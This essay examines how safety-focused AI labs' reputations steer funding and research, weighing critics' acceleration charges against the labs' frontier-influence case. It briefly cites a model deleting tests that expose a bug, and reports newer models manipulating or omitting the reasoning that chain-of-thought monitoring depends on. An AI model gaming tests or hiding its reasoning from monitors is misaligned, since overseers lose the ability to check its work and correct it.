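# How a safety-focused AI lab's reputation shapes funding and research in the AI race

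## How one lab's success tells others what to build

A safety-focused lab is an AI developer that gives reducing the dangers of advanced AI as a main reason it exists, whether or not it acts accordingly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence fit that description, and DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) fits it a little more loosely. All four also build, or hope to build, the kind of system whose dangers worry them. When one of them succeeds, rival companies, investors and academic researchers learn which methods work, and some change their plans. Critics say this has sped up a race the labs hoped to steer. The labs' defenders reply that the race was coming anyway, and that a developer has to be near the front to have any influence over it.

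### Language models, scaling and alignment

The race is mostly about language models, which are programs that predict how a piece of text continues. Developers start with a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and have it predict the next word in an enormous amount of writing. After each round of predictions, they change the parameters slightly to make the right word more likely. After enough rounds, the program can also translate, answer questions and write computer code, because each of these tasks can be done by continuing a text.

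Developers do not write out the rules that a finished model follows. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that AI is "grown more than designed", and that the company's large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them. This is one reason for labs to watch each other closely. If a developer cannot predict from theory what a large, expensive run will produce, it can learn a good deal from the outcome of another lab's run.

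Scaling means improving a model by training it with more computing power, more data and more parameters. A scaling law is a formula, which researchers fit to experiments, that predicts how a model's error falls as those quantities grow. A simple version looks like this:

error = k × C^(−a)

Here C is the computing power, and k and a are constants that researchers estimate from small runs. If a were 0.05 (a value chosen for illustration), each tenfold increase in computing power would cut the remaining error by about 11%. The formula doesn't predict which new skills will come with the lower error, but it makes a very large run look less risky. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that several of the company's future founders worked out such laws in 2019. The same team then led the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, partly because of them. Pachocki says OpenAI itself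 became convinced about scaling around 2017 and then sought far more computing power than it had planned to use.

Capabilities research aims to increase what an AI system can do, and alignment research aims to make the system try to do what people want. A capable model can still be misaligned if, for example, it is able to repair a faulty program but instead deletes the tests that reveal the fault. The two kinds of research are harder to separate in practice. Anthropic counts developing better-behaved models as alignment work but grants that the techniques are often "economically valuable". Pachocki says that concrete progress on alignment has mostly been intertwined with general progress in AI. Richard Ngo, a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, goes further in *What just happened?* (2026), arguing that the distinction has lost most of its meaning because alignment researchers did so much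 to advance capabilities. If he is even partly right, a safety result can also show a rival how to make a better product.

### The four labs

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any cognitive task a person can. Legg told TIME in 2023 that he often raised the risks of AGI with job applicants to see how they reacted. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs, Greg Brockman as chief technology officer and Ilya Sutskever as research director. OpenAI (2015) wrote in its founding statement that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela, who had run safety and policy there, founded Anthropic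 in 2021. At least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*. In 2023 Anthropic warned that competitive races could lead corporations or nations to deploy untrustworthy AI, with possibly catastrophic results. Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, as Fortune (2024) reported. In its public statement, the company calls building a safe superintelligence the most important technical problem of our time and promises to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, but it describes no particular danger.

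Two of these labs grew out of a third, and their founders already had a record of work. When Anthropic (2021) announced its launch, it had no product and listed its team's earlier work, including GPT-3 and scaling laws.

### The guiding-star effect

A respected lab's results can influence people who will never work with the lab. When those results persuade others that a technical approach is promising, attention, money and researchers move to it. We can call this the guiding-star effect. It can work in three ways: through proof that something is possible, the credibility of whoever reports it, and the appeal of the lab's cause.

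Outsiders need little trust in a lab to believe that something is possible if they can try it themselves. Some of the labs' conduct makes sense only if they believe that such demonstrations influence others. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally does not publish capabilities research and tries to be careful about demonstrating advanced capabilities. It had trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, and it began to deploy Claude only once the gap to the best public models had narrowed. OpenAI also considered how much publicity to give its model GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) concedes that a quiet announcement has limited effect when a model has new abilities that people can easily access. Work outside safety-focused labs can also influence others. In Patel's interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg said that AlphaGo,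 DeepMind's Go-playing program, changed some people's minds about AI, but he also described ImageNet, an image-recognition project that DeepMind had no part in, as very influential in attracting investment.

Credibility matters more when outsiders cannot check a result, or have no time to. The clearest evidence that names sway expert judgement comes from peer review, in which researchers assess each other's papers. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports an experiment at a computer science conference in which each paper went to four reviewers, two of whom could see the authors' names and employers. Seeing these details multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63 for famous authors, 1.58 for top universities and 2.10 for top companies. With the company multiplier, a paper that had an even chance of a positive review would have about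 a 68% chance. The two groups of reviewers may have differed in other ways, because reviewers asked for the papers they wanted and those who could see names leaned towards top institutions.

A well-known name also affects whether people look at a piece of work at all. *Pandora's Box* describes an experiment in which a group from the University of Innsbruck invited 3,300 researchers to review an economics paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known former student of his. Some invitations named only Smith, some only Inoua, and some neither. Of the researchers who saw Smith's name, 38.5% agreed to review, compared with 30.7% of those who saw no name and 28.5% of those who saw Inoua's. The version under Smith's name also received the highest marks.

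Both experiments tested scientific prestige, not a reputation for caution. An investor with a billion dollars to place also has more reason than a conference reviewer to check whether a lab deserves its reputation. A lab known for worrying about AI may gain some credibility when it reports that an approach works, because it seems to be admitting something unwelcome, but sceptics may see the lab's warnings as advertising.

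The most direct effect of a reputation for caution is to make a lab's cause more appealing, which can attract money and staff that would otherwise stay away. In 2015 OpenAI offered researchers a non-profit with no need to earn a return, and hoped that its goal and structure would be "what matters most to the best in the field". Its backers pledged $1 billion on those terms. Safe Superintelligence likewise invites engineers to do their life's work on the problem it is named after. But a recruit who would have done the same work at Google adds nothing to the total effort by joining a safety-focused lab. The cause also did not always attract people. Legg recalled that DeepMind's first safety hire, in about 2013, would only agree to work on safety part-time, because dropping capabilities research might have hurt his career. Legg thinks DeepMind's papers later gave the subject some credibility.

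### A worked example

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much the source of a result can matter. Suppose an investor gives an approach to AI a 10% chance of working, and funds anything above 30%. If the approach works, a group that tries it will report a good result 80% of the time. If it does not work, an unknown group may still report a good result 40% of the time, through luck, error or selective reporting, while a careful and trusted lab would do so only 10% of the time. A good result from the unknown group is therefore twice as likely if the approach works as if it does not (80 against 40), and one from the trusted lab is eight times as likely (80 against 10).

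The rule for revising a belief, known as Bayes' theorem, is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the result is if the approach works

A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. After the unknown group's result, the odds are 2 to 9, a chance of 2 in 11 (about 18%), and the investor keeps the money. After the trusted lab's result, the odds are 8 to 9, a chance of 8 in 17 (about 47%), and the investor pays, even though both groups may have found the same thing. The investor is right to give more weight to a source that rarely raises false alarms.

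Suppose a second unknown group independently gets the same result. The odds double again, to 4 to 9, and the chance rises to about 31%, just enough for funding. The trusted lab would then only have brought the money forward by however long the second group would have taken. A cause's appeal doesn't change these odds, but it lowers the chance an investor requires. An investor who cared about safety might back a safety-focused group at 15%, so the 18% chance before the second result would already be enough.

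The example also shows how the effect could become too strong. Five investors may all act on the trusted lab's announcement. If a sixth treats their decisions as five pieces of evidence in addition to the announcement, that investor has counted one result six times.

### Direction, speed and influence

People arguing about the labs often conflate three questions: whether such a signal changes the field's direction, whether it changes the field's speed, and whether the influence the lab gains outweighs the harm. The answers can differ. If researchers leave robotics for language models, the field's direction has changed, but overall progress may be no faster. More money for an approach that everyone has already adopted speeds up progress without changing its direction. And someone can believe that a lab sped up progress and still think it was right to do so.

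To judge whether one lab's success changed what others built, it is most useful to know what rivals were working on before the result appeared, what they did afterwards, and what reasons they gave at the time. It also helps to know whose ideas they adopted. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) traced the technical innovations in the ten largest publicly documented language models, as of June 2023, to the companies that introduced them. Developers had adopted innovations from Google (excluding DeepMind) most often and OpenAI's about a third as often, with Meta and DeepMind behind. This counts against the view that safety-focused labs supplied most of the ideas. But it doesn't show who persuaded whom to spend heavily on combining those innovations, and the guiding-star effect is about persuasion. Ngo addresses persuasion more directly in *What just happened?*, where he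 says the scaling-laws paper did a lot to make academic researchers see AGI as plausible, though this is one participant's recollection and not a measurement. Citations can be measured, but the counts don't show why papers were cited. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022 and found that industry-funded work drew more citations. Reputation could explain that, but so could better papers or more computing power.

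A lab's effect on speed is harder to judge, because it depends on what would have happened if the lab had not acted, or had acted differently. It would help to know how close the next group was to the same result, and whether money, computing power, people or belief was holding the field back at the time. When Patel asked about DeepMind's effect, Legg answered, "I think we have accelerated capabilities", but added that many of the same things would have happened before long. He said researchers about to publish often find that somebody else has a very similar idea coming out. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI tried to estimate its own effect by recruiting forecasters with good track records and asking them about "acceleration risk", its term for racing that lowers safety standards, spreads bad norms and brings advanced AI sooner. They predicted that holding the model back for another six months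 would reduce the acceleration, and so would a quieter announcement than GPT-3 had received. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* does not quantify either reduction, and it calls the method experimental.

Whether the lab's influence justifies its work depends partly on how much it sped up the field, since lost time is most of the harm. Anthropic acknowledges the trade-off. It wants to avoid safety research that hastens the deployment of dangerous technology, but it also thinks that cautious researchers who stay far behind the most capable systems will learn too little. The relevant evidence is cases in which a rival or a government acted more safely than it would have without the lab. It also matters whether the lab used its position when doing so required a sacrifice. A lab that got every competitor to test its models for dangerous abilities may have done more good than harm if it brought the field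 forward by a month, but its work would be much harder to defend if it brought the field forward by two years.

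## The critics' case: concern about safety helped start and pay for the race

Some of the labs' harshest critics share their fear of advanced AI, but they argue that this fear did much of the damage. By their account, few people in the early 2010s expected anyone to build AGI soon, and many of those who did were also worried about it. These worried people saw earlier than most where the technology was heading. Their worry gave them a reason to build it, brought them colleagues and donors who might not have helped an ordinary company, and made their friends slow to object. Their successes then drew in the rest of the industry. In the comments on his August 2026 essay *What just happened?*, Ngo says that people who thought clearly enough to take alignment seriously advanced capabilities far more than equally clever mainstream researchers, even when they didn't mean to.

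### Ellen's case against Anthropic's founders

In 2025 Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, made a detailed case against Anthropic. He called its early researchers "moderate accelerationists", based on their actions rather than their aims. Ellen accepts that they had safety concerns and tried to delay releases, but says they repeatedly chose courses of action that sped up AI and gave flawed safety reasons for doing so. He says his case is "not a balanced analysis" because Anthropic's staff already argue well for their own side and he set out to supply the other.

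Ellen focuses on eight people who worked together at OpenAI and went on to found, lead or advise Anthropic. He accuses them of scaling up OpenAI's GPT models and then founding a company that competed on capabilities. He thinks each of these steps brought advanced AI so much closer that nothing the group did later could make up for it. He also accuses Anthropic of lobbying for weak rules, working with the US military, and dwelling on distant dangers with cheap remedies while playing down present harms that would be costly to fix, but these accusations don't bear directly on the speed of the race.

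Ellen finds that the group gave three reasons for scaling, and rejects all three. The first was that somebody else would soon do it, but Ellen replies that no other company was ready to train such models on so much text. The second was that a lead would give OpenAI time to make its models safe before releasing them. That would work only if OpenAI's leaders held the models back, and they soon sold access to GPT-3. The third was that using up spare computing power early would prevent a sudden jump later, but Ellen points out that when labs buy more chips, chipmakers produce more.

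Ellen also calls the release of the 2020 scaling-laws paper reckless because it drew competitors' attention to faster scaling. By his count, four of Anthropic's seven founders worked on the paper.

The claim that safety-minded people paid for the race is harder to prove. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who both fund AI safety work, invested in Anthropic's first round, and Sam Bankman-Fried put in $500 million about a year later, but Amazon eventually invested $8 billion. Tallinn has replied that Anthropic could have raised as much without him and Moskovitz, perhaps on better terms, though he accepts that having investors known to care about safety may have helped it recruit its first staff. If he is right, Anthropic may have benefited more from their approval than from their money.

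Ellen acknowledges that people outside the safety community also built the GPT models, and that he leaves out good things Anthropic has done. He gives technical safety research almost no weight, because he sees no progress large enough to justify the speed-up and doubts that anyone can ever control AGI well enough. His argument relies heavily on that doubt. If nobody can make AGI safe, no amount of safety research could make up for a lost year, and the verdict on Anthropic hardly depends on what its researchers found. Someone who thinks the research might succeed has to weigh it against the lost time. If Ellen is right, a few years' delay would also only postpone disaster unless people used the time to stop the technology altogether. He thinks they could, since governments have banned technologies before.

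### How building the models came to count as alignment research

Ngo's *What just happened?* is broader, and some of it is first-hand, because he joined DeepMind in 2018 and later worked at OpenAI. He argues that people at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all used safety to justify scaling, until "alignment research" could mean almost anything.

At OpenAI, Amodei wanted a stronger language model partly so that people could give it feedback and talk to it meaningfully about human values. Ngo understands that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher there, opposed scaling up for this purpose, while his colleague Geoffrey Irving supported it. By 2021 John Schulman, one of OpenAI's first researchers, was working on WebGPT, which let a model browse the internet. Ngo remembers him presenting it as an alignment project because a model that could look things up would be more honest. Several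 researchers who cared about alignment joined the project, and WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. A commenter who was on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team recalls telling everyone involved that the honesty argument was poor, but the project went ahead.

DeepMind's leaders expected AGI to come from agents that learned in virtual worlds, and took little interest in the first GPT models. Ngo credits Irving, who had moved from OpenAI, with turning the lab towards language models. Colleagues argued that good safety research needed larger models, and that language models were a safer route to AGI than agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards).

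DeepMind fits the critics' account less well in one respect. A commenter who worked in its communications and policy group from 2018 recalls that the lab guided researchers to dismiss questions about human extinction from AI as science-fiction alarmism. Changing that took months of internal lobbying. Safety arguments may have influenced DeepMind's own researchers, but the lab was not using fear of extinction to impress outsiders.

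Anthropic's first paper described training a helpful, honest and harmless assistant as a way to tackle alignment directly. Ngo objects that the company was building an assistant so that it would have something to train, rather than improving the behaviour of an existing one. He sees the same problem in Anthropic's more recent attempts to automate alignment research, since a model that is good at such research will probably be good at capabilities research too.

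Ngo thinks this happened because two weaknesses reinforced each other. People who want to work on a project can always justify it by imagining some future in which it helps, and almost nobody in the field would publicly challenge a bad argument from a powerful colleague. Ngo includes himself in this criticism. While writing the essay, he found that he had once downvoted a post about the field's failure to criticise AI companies, and he thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

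### The chain of justification

In a reply to commenters on *What just happened?*, Ngo gives what he calls a very stylised account of how the meaning of alignment research stretched. His account starts with work on the hard problem of how to make a system much more capable than its makers do what they want. He includes here the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for theoretical research, and Christiano's work before he joined OpenAI.

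Christiano then helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI, as part of work meant to make that research possible. RLHF trains a model towards answers that people rate more highly, and he saw it as a step towards better ways of supervising AI. Because he had worked on the hard problem and won several arguments against MIRI, people began to treat his engineering as typical alignment research. Ngo says Christiano did not write up his reasons at the time, which made them hard to criticise.

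Amodei then scaled up the models, arguing that work like Christiano's needed stronger ones. This put scaling two steps away from the problem it was supposed to help solve. Nobody publicly challenged the argument, according to Ngo, and people came to see Amodei as a model of someone who cares about alignment. That reputation helped him build Anthropic.

A chain like this can be weak even if each link looks reasonable. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that larger models lead to better research on human feedback, and a 50% chance that such research leads to progress on the hard problem. Scaling then has a 25% chance of helping in this way, while its effect on capabilities is close to certain. Christiano's engineering gained credibility from his theory, and Amodei's scaling gained credibility from that engineering, but the credibility did not shrink at each step as the odds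 did.

Ngo adds that the better supervision methods that were supposed to follow RLHF mostly never arrived. Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies such methods, defends Christiano's choice to start with the simple one. Marks argues that if researchers skip it, they cannot tell whether a complicated method works for the reasons they think it does. That is a good reason to study RLHF, but it does not by itself justify making the models larger.

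Another comment, by Jan Kulveit of the Prague research group Alignment of Complex Systems, helps explain why the credibility went to people who built things. In early 2023 the group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them room for working notes, and decided not to write them up. "You get ~zero credit for steps not taken," he says. The group then had trouble keeping staff and raising money, although its funding has grown since the start of 2026. If a field rewards people for what they build and not for what they hold back, many of its best-known figures will be builders, whatever they believe about the danger.

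### Good work and a shared banner

Marks then restated the charge against people like himself in the form that made most sense to him. The argument is that even if his research is good for the world, calling it AI safety makes that label more respected, and recruiters at AI companies can use that. They might tell a candidate for a capabilities job that joining would indirectly support safety work like his. On this view, Marks should publicly give up the label even if he continues the research.

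He replied that people are drawn too easily into disputes between groups and overrate how much those disputes matter. He avoids denouncing or cheering for factions because he wants readers to take his public statements at face value. But he did advise people choosing a career that accelerating their preferred AI developer is very unlikely to be the best way to improve the world, and that a developer's staff may exaggerate how much good a job there would do.

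Marks has explained why he won't fight over the label, but he has not denied that recruiters can exploit it. Neither he nor Ngo gives figures on how often recruiters succeed.

Ngo answered that Marks had captured only part of his concern, because giving up a corrupted label would not repair the reasoning that let people corrupt it. Marks had compared some safety researchers to engineers who make weapons more accurate to spare civilians, knowing that this also helps their army fight. Ngo liked the comparison and extended it to a group that sees the First World War coming. Its members improve the targeting of weapons, their success attracts vast investment in arms, and newcomers who want to prevent war join them because improving weapons now looks like the way to do it. By then, he says, the group can no longer tell its sincere members from those who are rationalising or lying.

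### Each lab as an answer to the last

Ellen thinks that much the same thing has happened three times. The founders of a lab talk about safety, recruit and raise money among people who share their fears, and then come to depend on a large technology company. Their supporters lose trust in them and back a new lab. DeepMind took early money from Peter Thiel and Tallinn, and Google later bought it. Altman and Musk started OpenAI because, in Ellen's telling, they distrusted DeepMind under Google, and OpenAI came to rely on Microsoft. Amodei's group left OpenAI to start Anthropic because they distrusted Altman, and then took billions from Amazon. *What just happened?* argues more sharply that Amodei, by racing for OpenAI, did much to create the problem that he now says he is solving by racing for Anthropic.

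Ellen's list stops at Anthropic. Safe Superintelligence might be a fourth case, since Sutskever also came from OpenAI, but leaving a company does not prove distrust of it. The journalist Karen Hao, on whose reporting Ellen relies, concludes that even the split that led to Anthropic was about power as well as safety.

The pattern matters because, according to Ngo, researchers at all three companies excuse their work by saying that someone else would build the technology anyway. The excuse is weaker if the most likely "someone else" was usually another group that said it was worried about AI. If three safety-focused labs were due to make the same breakthrough today, in six months and in a year, the first company outside the group might need three years. The first lab would then delay the breakthrough by only six months if it held back alone, but all three together could delay it by three years.

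If only the first lab holds back, the world gains six months, and if only the second or third does, it gains nothing, because the first has already succeeded. Each lab can therefore correctly say that its own decision accelerates progress by at most six months. But the world would gain three years if all three held back, so most of the acceleration comes from their combined decisions, and no single lab is accountable for it.

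The result depends heavily on how far behind the outside company is. If it were seven months behind instead of three years, all three labs together could delay the breakthrough by only seven months, and the excuse would be nearly right. The labs would also have to trust one another to hold back, which is difficult because each new lab grew out of distrust of an older one.

Ngo's remedy is for people to decide as if they were choosing for many others in a similar position. But this rule can also be used against him. A commenter who favours working at the labs argued that if everyone who feared AI left, people without that fear would build it.

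### Speed, harm and motive

The critics are making three separate claims: that the labs sped AI up, that this was bad, and that the labs' reasoning was self-serving.

Ellen guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, drawing on Hao's view that only OpenAI could have set off the race. Ngo thinks Hao is wrong, because computing power was getting steadily cheaper and others would have built large language models eventually. But he still counts the launch of ChatGPT among the events that did most to accelerate AI. A commenter who disputes much of *What just happened?* thinks the safety community sped up AI by two to four years at most. That is close to Ellen's guess, so the two disagree less about speed than about harm, since the commenter doesn't think the effect matters very much.

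To show that the speed-up was bad, a critic has to argue that people would have used the extra years well, and that the labs' safety work has not made up for losing them. Marks says that this question decides his view. He accepts that he is following much the same approach as Christiano, and would change course if he became convinced that it had made things worse, but so far he isn't. He argues that many of the faults customers notice are alignment faults, so any progress on alignment will make AI more profitable. He also thinks that today's systems could easily be worse, since they could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't, and much of their reasoning appears in text that people can read. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected but attributes most of them to luck. He declines to say whether speeding AI up was bad overall, because he does not think he can judge that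 reliably.

Ngo bases his case on motive, and his evidence is uneven. Altman had argued that faster progress towards AGI would reduce an overhang, meaning unused computing power that could allow a sudden jump in capabilities. Ngo then learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which seems to contradict that argument because the factories would create more computing power. Ngo also finds it suspicious that researchers called language models safer because they feared reinforcement learning, then applied reinforcement learning to them. This is weaker evidence, since someone can fear a method in general and still think a limited use of it is worthwhile.

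Inferring motives from results can also lead to mistakes. Ngo had praised outsiders who kept dangerous ideas to themselves, and contrasted them with Amodei, who he said was unwilling to hold back even the scaling-laws paper. Commenters told him that the paper's publication had been delayed by about six months, and one had heard from a "well-placed source" that Amodei opposed publishing it at all. Ngo retracted the claim, explaining that he had inferred Amodei's attitude from his role as team leader and the paper's senior author. The paper may still have influenced other researchers, but it is now poor evidence that Amodei was careless. Ellen's charge of recklessness should be treated with the same caution.

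A commenter pointed out to Ngo that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder and one of the field's most pessimistic thinkers, had welcomed an early paper on RLHF. Ngo said this moved him a little towards seeing the work as a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight. Another commenter noted that Yudkowsky had mainly praised the researchers for measuring how far they could push the method before it broke down.

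A more ordinary explanation for what the labs did is that their staff honestly disagreed with the critics. For example, someone who expects AI systems to do most of the alignment research will see less harm in making them more capable now. Ngo wants the field to treat arguments from hard-to-check counterfactuals as rationalisation unless the person making them has shown unusual integrity. A commenter objected that this rule would exclude too many strategies that might work. The rule would also apply to much of Ellen's argument, which depends on what Google, Microsoft and others would have done without OpenAI.

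Ngo's argument rests on motive, but it also depends partly on whether the safety community did harm. He concludes that people who tend to achieve the opposite of their stated goals should not have great power, which assumes that the community did achieve the opposite. Several commenters on *What just happened?* disputed that. One argued that if the community had never existed, alignment would be in a worse state at any given level of capabilities. Another accepted this but thought it fairer to compare the community's record with what its members could have done by refusing capabilities work and staying out of the labs. A commenter named Tom thought most of Anthropic's staff might have worked on alignment in that case, and estimated that 90% now work on capabilities. He thinks that founding Anthropic has become a bet that the good the company does later will outweigh the harm so far, and he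 doubts that its founders had this in mind when they began.

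## The labs' case: only those at the frontier can influence it

Someone can accept most of the critics' account of the history and still think the labs were right to build powerful AI. The labs argue that several companies will develop it regardless of what any one of them decides, so a cautious developer that stays out changes only who leads. They also argue that a cautious developer near the front can study the dangers in real systems, show rivals that precautions are practical, and give governments evidence of what is coming.

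### The case in the labs' own words

In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how it wants its models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith call the company's strategy "a calculated bet". They write that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. Claude's commercial success is part of the strategy, they add, because it lets Anthropic do research on frontier models and gives it more influence over policy and industry norms.

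In the latest restatement of this case, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the odds of an AI disaster aren't fixed. They depend on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see what a model is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. On this view, a company that made these choices well and led others to do the same could leave the world safer than if the company did not exist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

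In September 2026, OpenAI's Pachocki explained that the company had organised its research around a few directions that scale well because he and his colleagues saw no other way to stay at the frontier and influence the effects of AGI. For much the same reason, OpenAI is now focusing its research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of developing their successors. Pachocki thinks no other approach will keep the company at the frontier. The work was far from complete at the time. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that a person still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours.

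The best reason Pachocki sees for training much smarter models quickly is to build defences against other AI systems. But he does not claim that greatly speeding up AI research is the right collective choice for researchers. He believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. He therefore thinks his company must take a step that he doubts is good for the field, which is close to the collective problem the critics describe.

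### Powerful AI is coming anyway

In 2023 Anthropic supported its forecast of rapid progress by citing a trend some of its staff had noticed, that the computing power going into the largest models was growing about tenfold a year. Training a model still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so there was plenty of room for growth. The company expected computing power to increase roughly a thousandfold over the next five years, and thought publicly available facts supported a greater than 10% chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade.

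This is good evidence that progress was predictable, but weaker evidence that it would have happened without the people predicting it. Anthropic's founders had led the training of GPT-3, which used about 250 times as much computing power as GPT-2, so they helped create the trend they later extrapolated.

Amodei still considers a pause infeasible. He also considers it undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can make AI safe. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

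How much difference any one lab made depends on what its rivals were already doing, but one objection would apply even if they were close behind. So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, addresses the excuse that lab leaders can't stop the race but can take part more safely than their competitors. So8res, the username of MIRI's Nate Soares, is unsure whether that makes it moral to build a technology that threatens everyone. He is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater duty to change the circumstances. On this view, a lab can't treat the race as unchangeable while governments and the public are listening to it.

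Anthropic has partly met that demand. In his essay, Amodei proposes a law with risk assessments, independent testing, outside evaluators working inside companies, and limits on the speed of development. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed some of its own training. Both steps suggest that the speed of the race is partly a matter of choice, though neither shows that the race could have been stopped earlier.

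The claim of inevitability also has to apply to both harms and benefits. A commenter on *What just happened?* called it "accounting fraud" to credit a lab with all the good it does while excusing the harm because somebody else would have done it. Treating the two differently can be justified when customers will pay for more capable models, so another company will probably supply them, but perhaps nobody will pay for unprofitable precautions. That justification fails for safety work that also improves the product. If a rival would have built the same model a few months later to please its customers, it might have made the same safety improvement for the same reason.

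### Safety research needs frontier models

Anthropic argued in 2023 that the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems near human level, so researchers without such systems would make little progress on them. Some safety methods work only with capable models. One is debate, in which models argue against each other to help a person judge an answer. Researchers also have to test how well a method works as models grow. Anthropic expected that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of the danger could come only from large models. It added that renting access to another company's model is not enough for work on the model's internal structure or training.

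The value of this research depends on how hard it is to make AI safe, and Anthropic described three possibilities. If it is easy, the company's work matters less because catastrophic failures are unlikely anyway. If it is hard but possible, good research could prevent them. If it is essentially impossible, Anthropic's job is to prove this and raise the alarm so that others can halt development. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company is great if the problems are difficult but its methods can solve them, but that the outlook is grim for everyone if they are much harder than that.

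Anthropic itself pointed out a problem with the plan for the worst case. A world where safety is impossible might look like one where it is easy until very powerful systems exist. The labs may therefore get the evidence only after building the systems they were supposed to warn against.

Another objection, drawn from OpenAI's experience, is that scaling can weaken the tools researchers use to study models. Pachocki says OpenAI has bet mainly on reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. The company tries to reward only the results of that reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. But OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on this method. Newer models mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. The models are also better at manipulating their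 own reasoning and can do more without writing any of it down.

This doesn't refute the case for studying frontier models, since the method became possible only when OpenAI built models that reasoned in text. But a lab can't assume a newer model will be easier to study just because it is more relevant. This also doesn't settle how close to the frontier a lab has to be. Anthropic used the first Claude for safety research before offering it to the public, so research on a large model does not require an immediate release. But a lab still has to fund its next model, which is the commercial half of the argument.

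### A leading lab can set norms and inform governments

Anthropic hopes for a race to the top, in which a competitive lab with good safety practices leads its rivals to adopt them. Amodei says that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes create similar pressure. Rivals can also adopt published safety methods, and a lab's analyses of risk can help the public oversee the industry.

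Matuschak found this part missing from Anthropic's 2023 statement. In his undated note *Anthropic*, he asked why other labs would pay attention to the company's safety work and how the company would relate to governments. Amodei's account answers the first question, but it relies on his own experience and gives no count of the practices that spread. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice non-profit, also says that Anthropic's 2023 safety policy seems to have influenced OpenAI and DeepMind. Matuschak's other objection was that founders, funders and employees would all have strong incentives to accelerate, so a promise to resist those incentives needed a much fuller justification.

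Amodei concedes that a leading company can pull others upwards with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote he adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. This makes the case for leading harder to establish. If a lab in third place could achieve most of the same influence, leading would add only a little more, which the lab would have to weigh against all the extra acceleration.

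*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) is the most detailed objection from inside the labs. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and left in the summer of 2026. He still thinks the founders were sincere and credits the company with sacrifices, including moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. But he says that staff who trust Anthropic more than its rivals have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and so find it easier to compromise on safety. He recalls that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement as desirable.

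Zarkesh also worries that this reasoning makes cooperation harder. If Anthropic races because it doesn't trust anyone else to lead, it has an incentive to keep thinking badly of its competitors. He points to OpenAI's recent decision to publish figures on how well its models predict text. Labs normally guard these figures closely, and sharing them could help labs agree on a pace. He considers the decision a real act of good faith, though he notes that OpenAI may expect to benefit from a limit on pace. The objection matters because the most good a leading lab could do is probably to bring about an agreement to slow down, which requires trusting its competitors.

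A lead could still give a lab time for safety work if the lab paused to do it. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) thinks Anthropic's real plan is to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause for alignment research. CA23 grants that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy, and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' practices. But CA23 estimates that Anthropic's lead is likely to be less than a month, which would be too short for most research projects, let alone for solving alignment.

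### Language models are a safer path than trial and error

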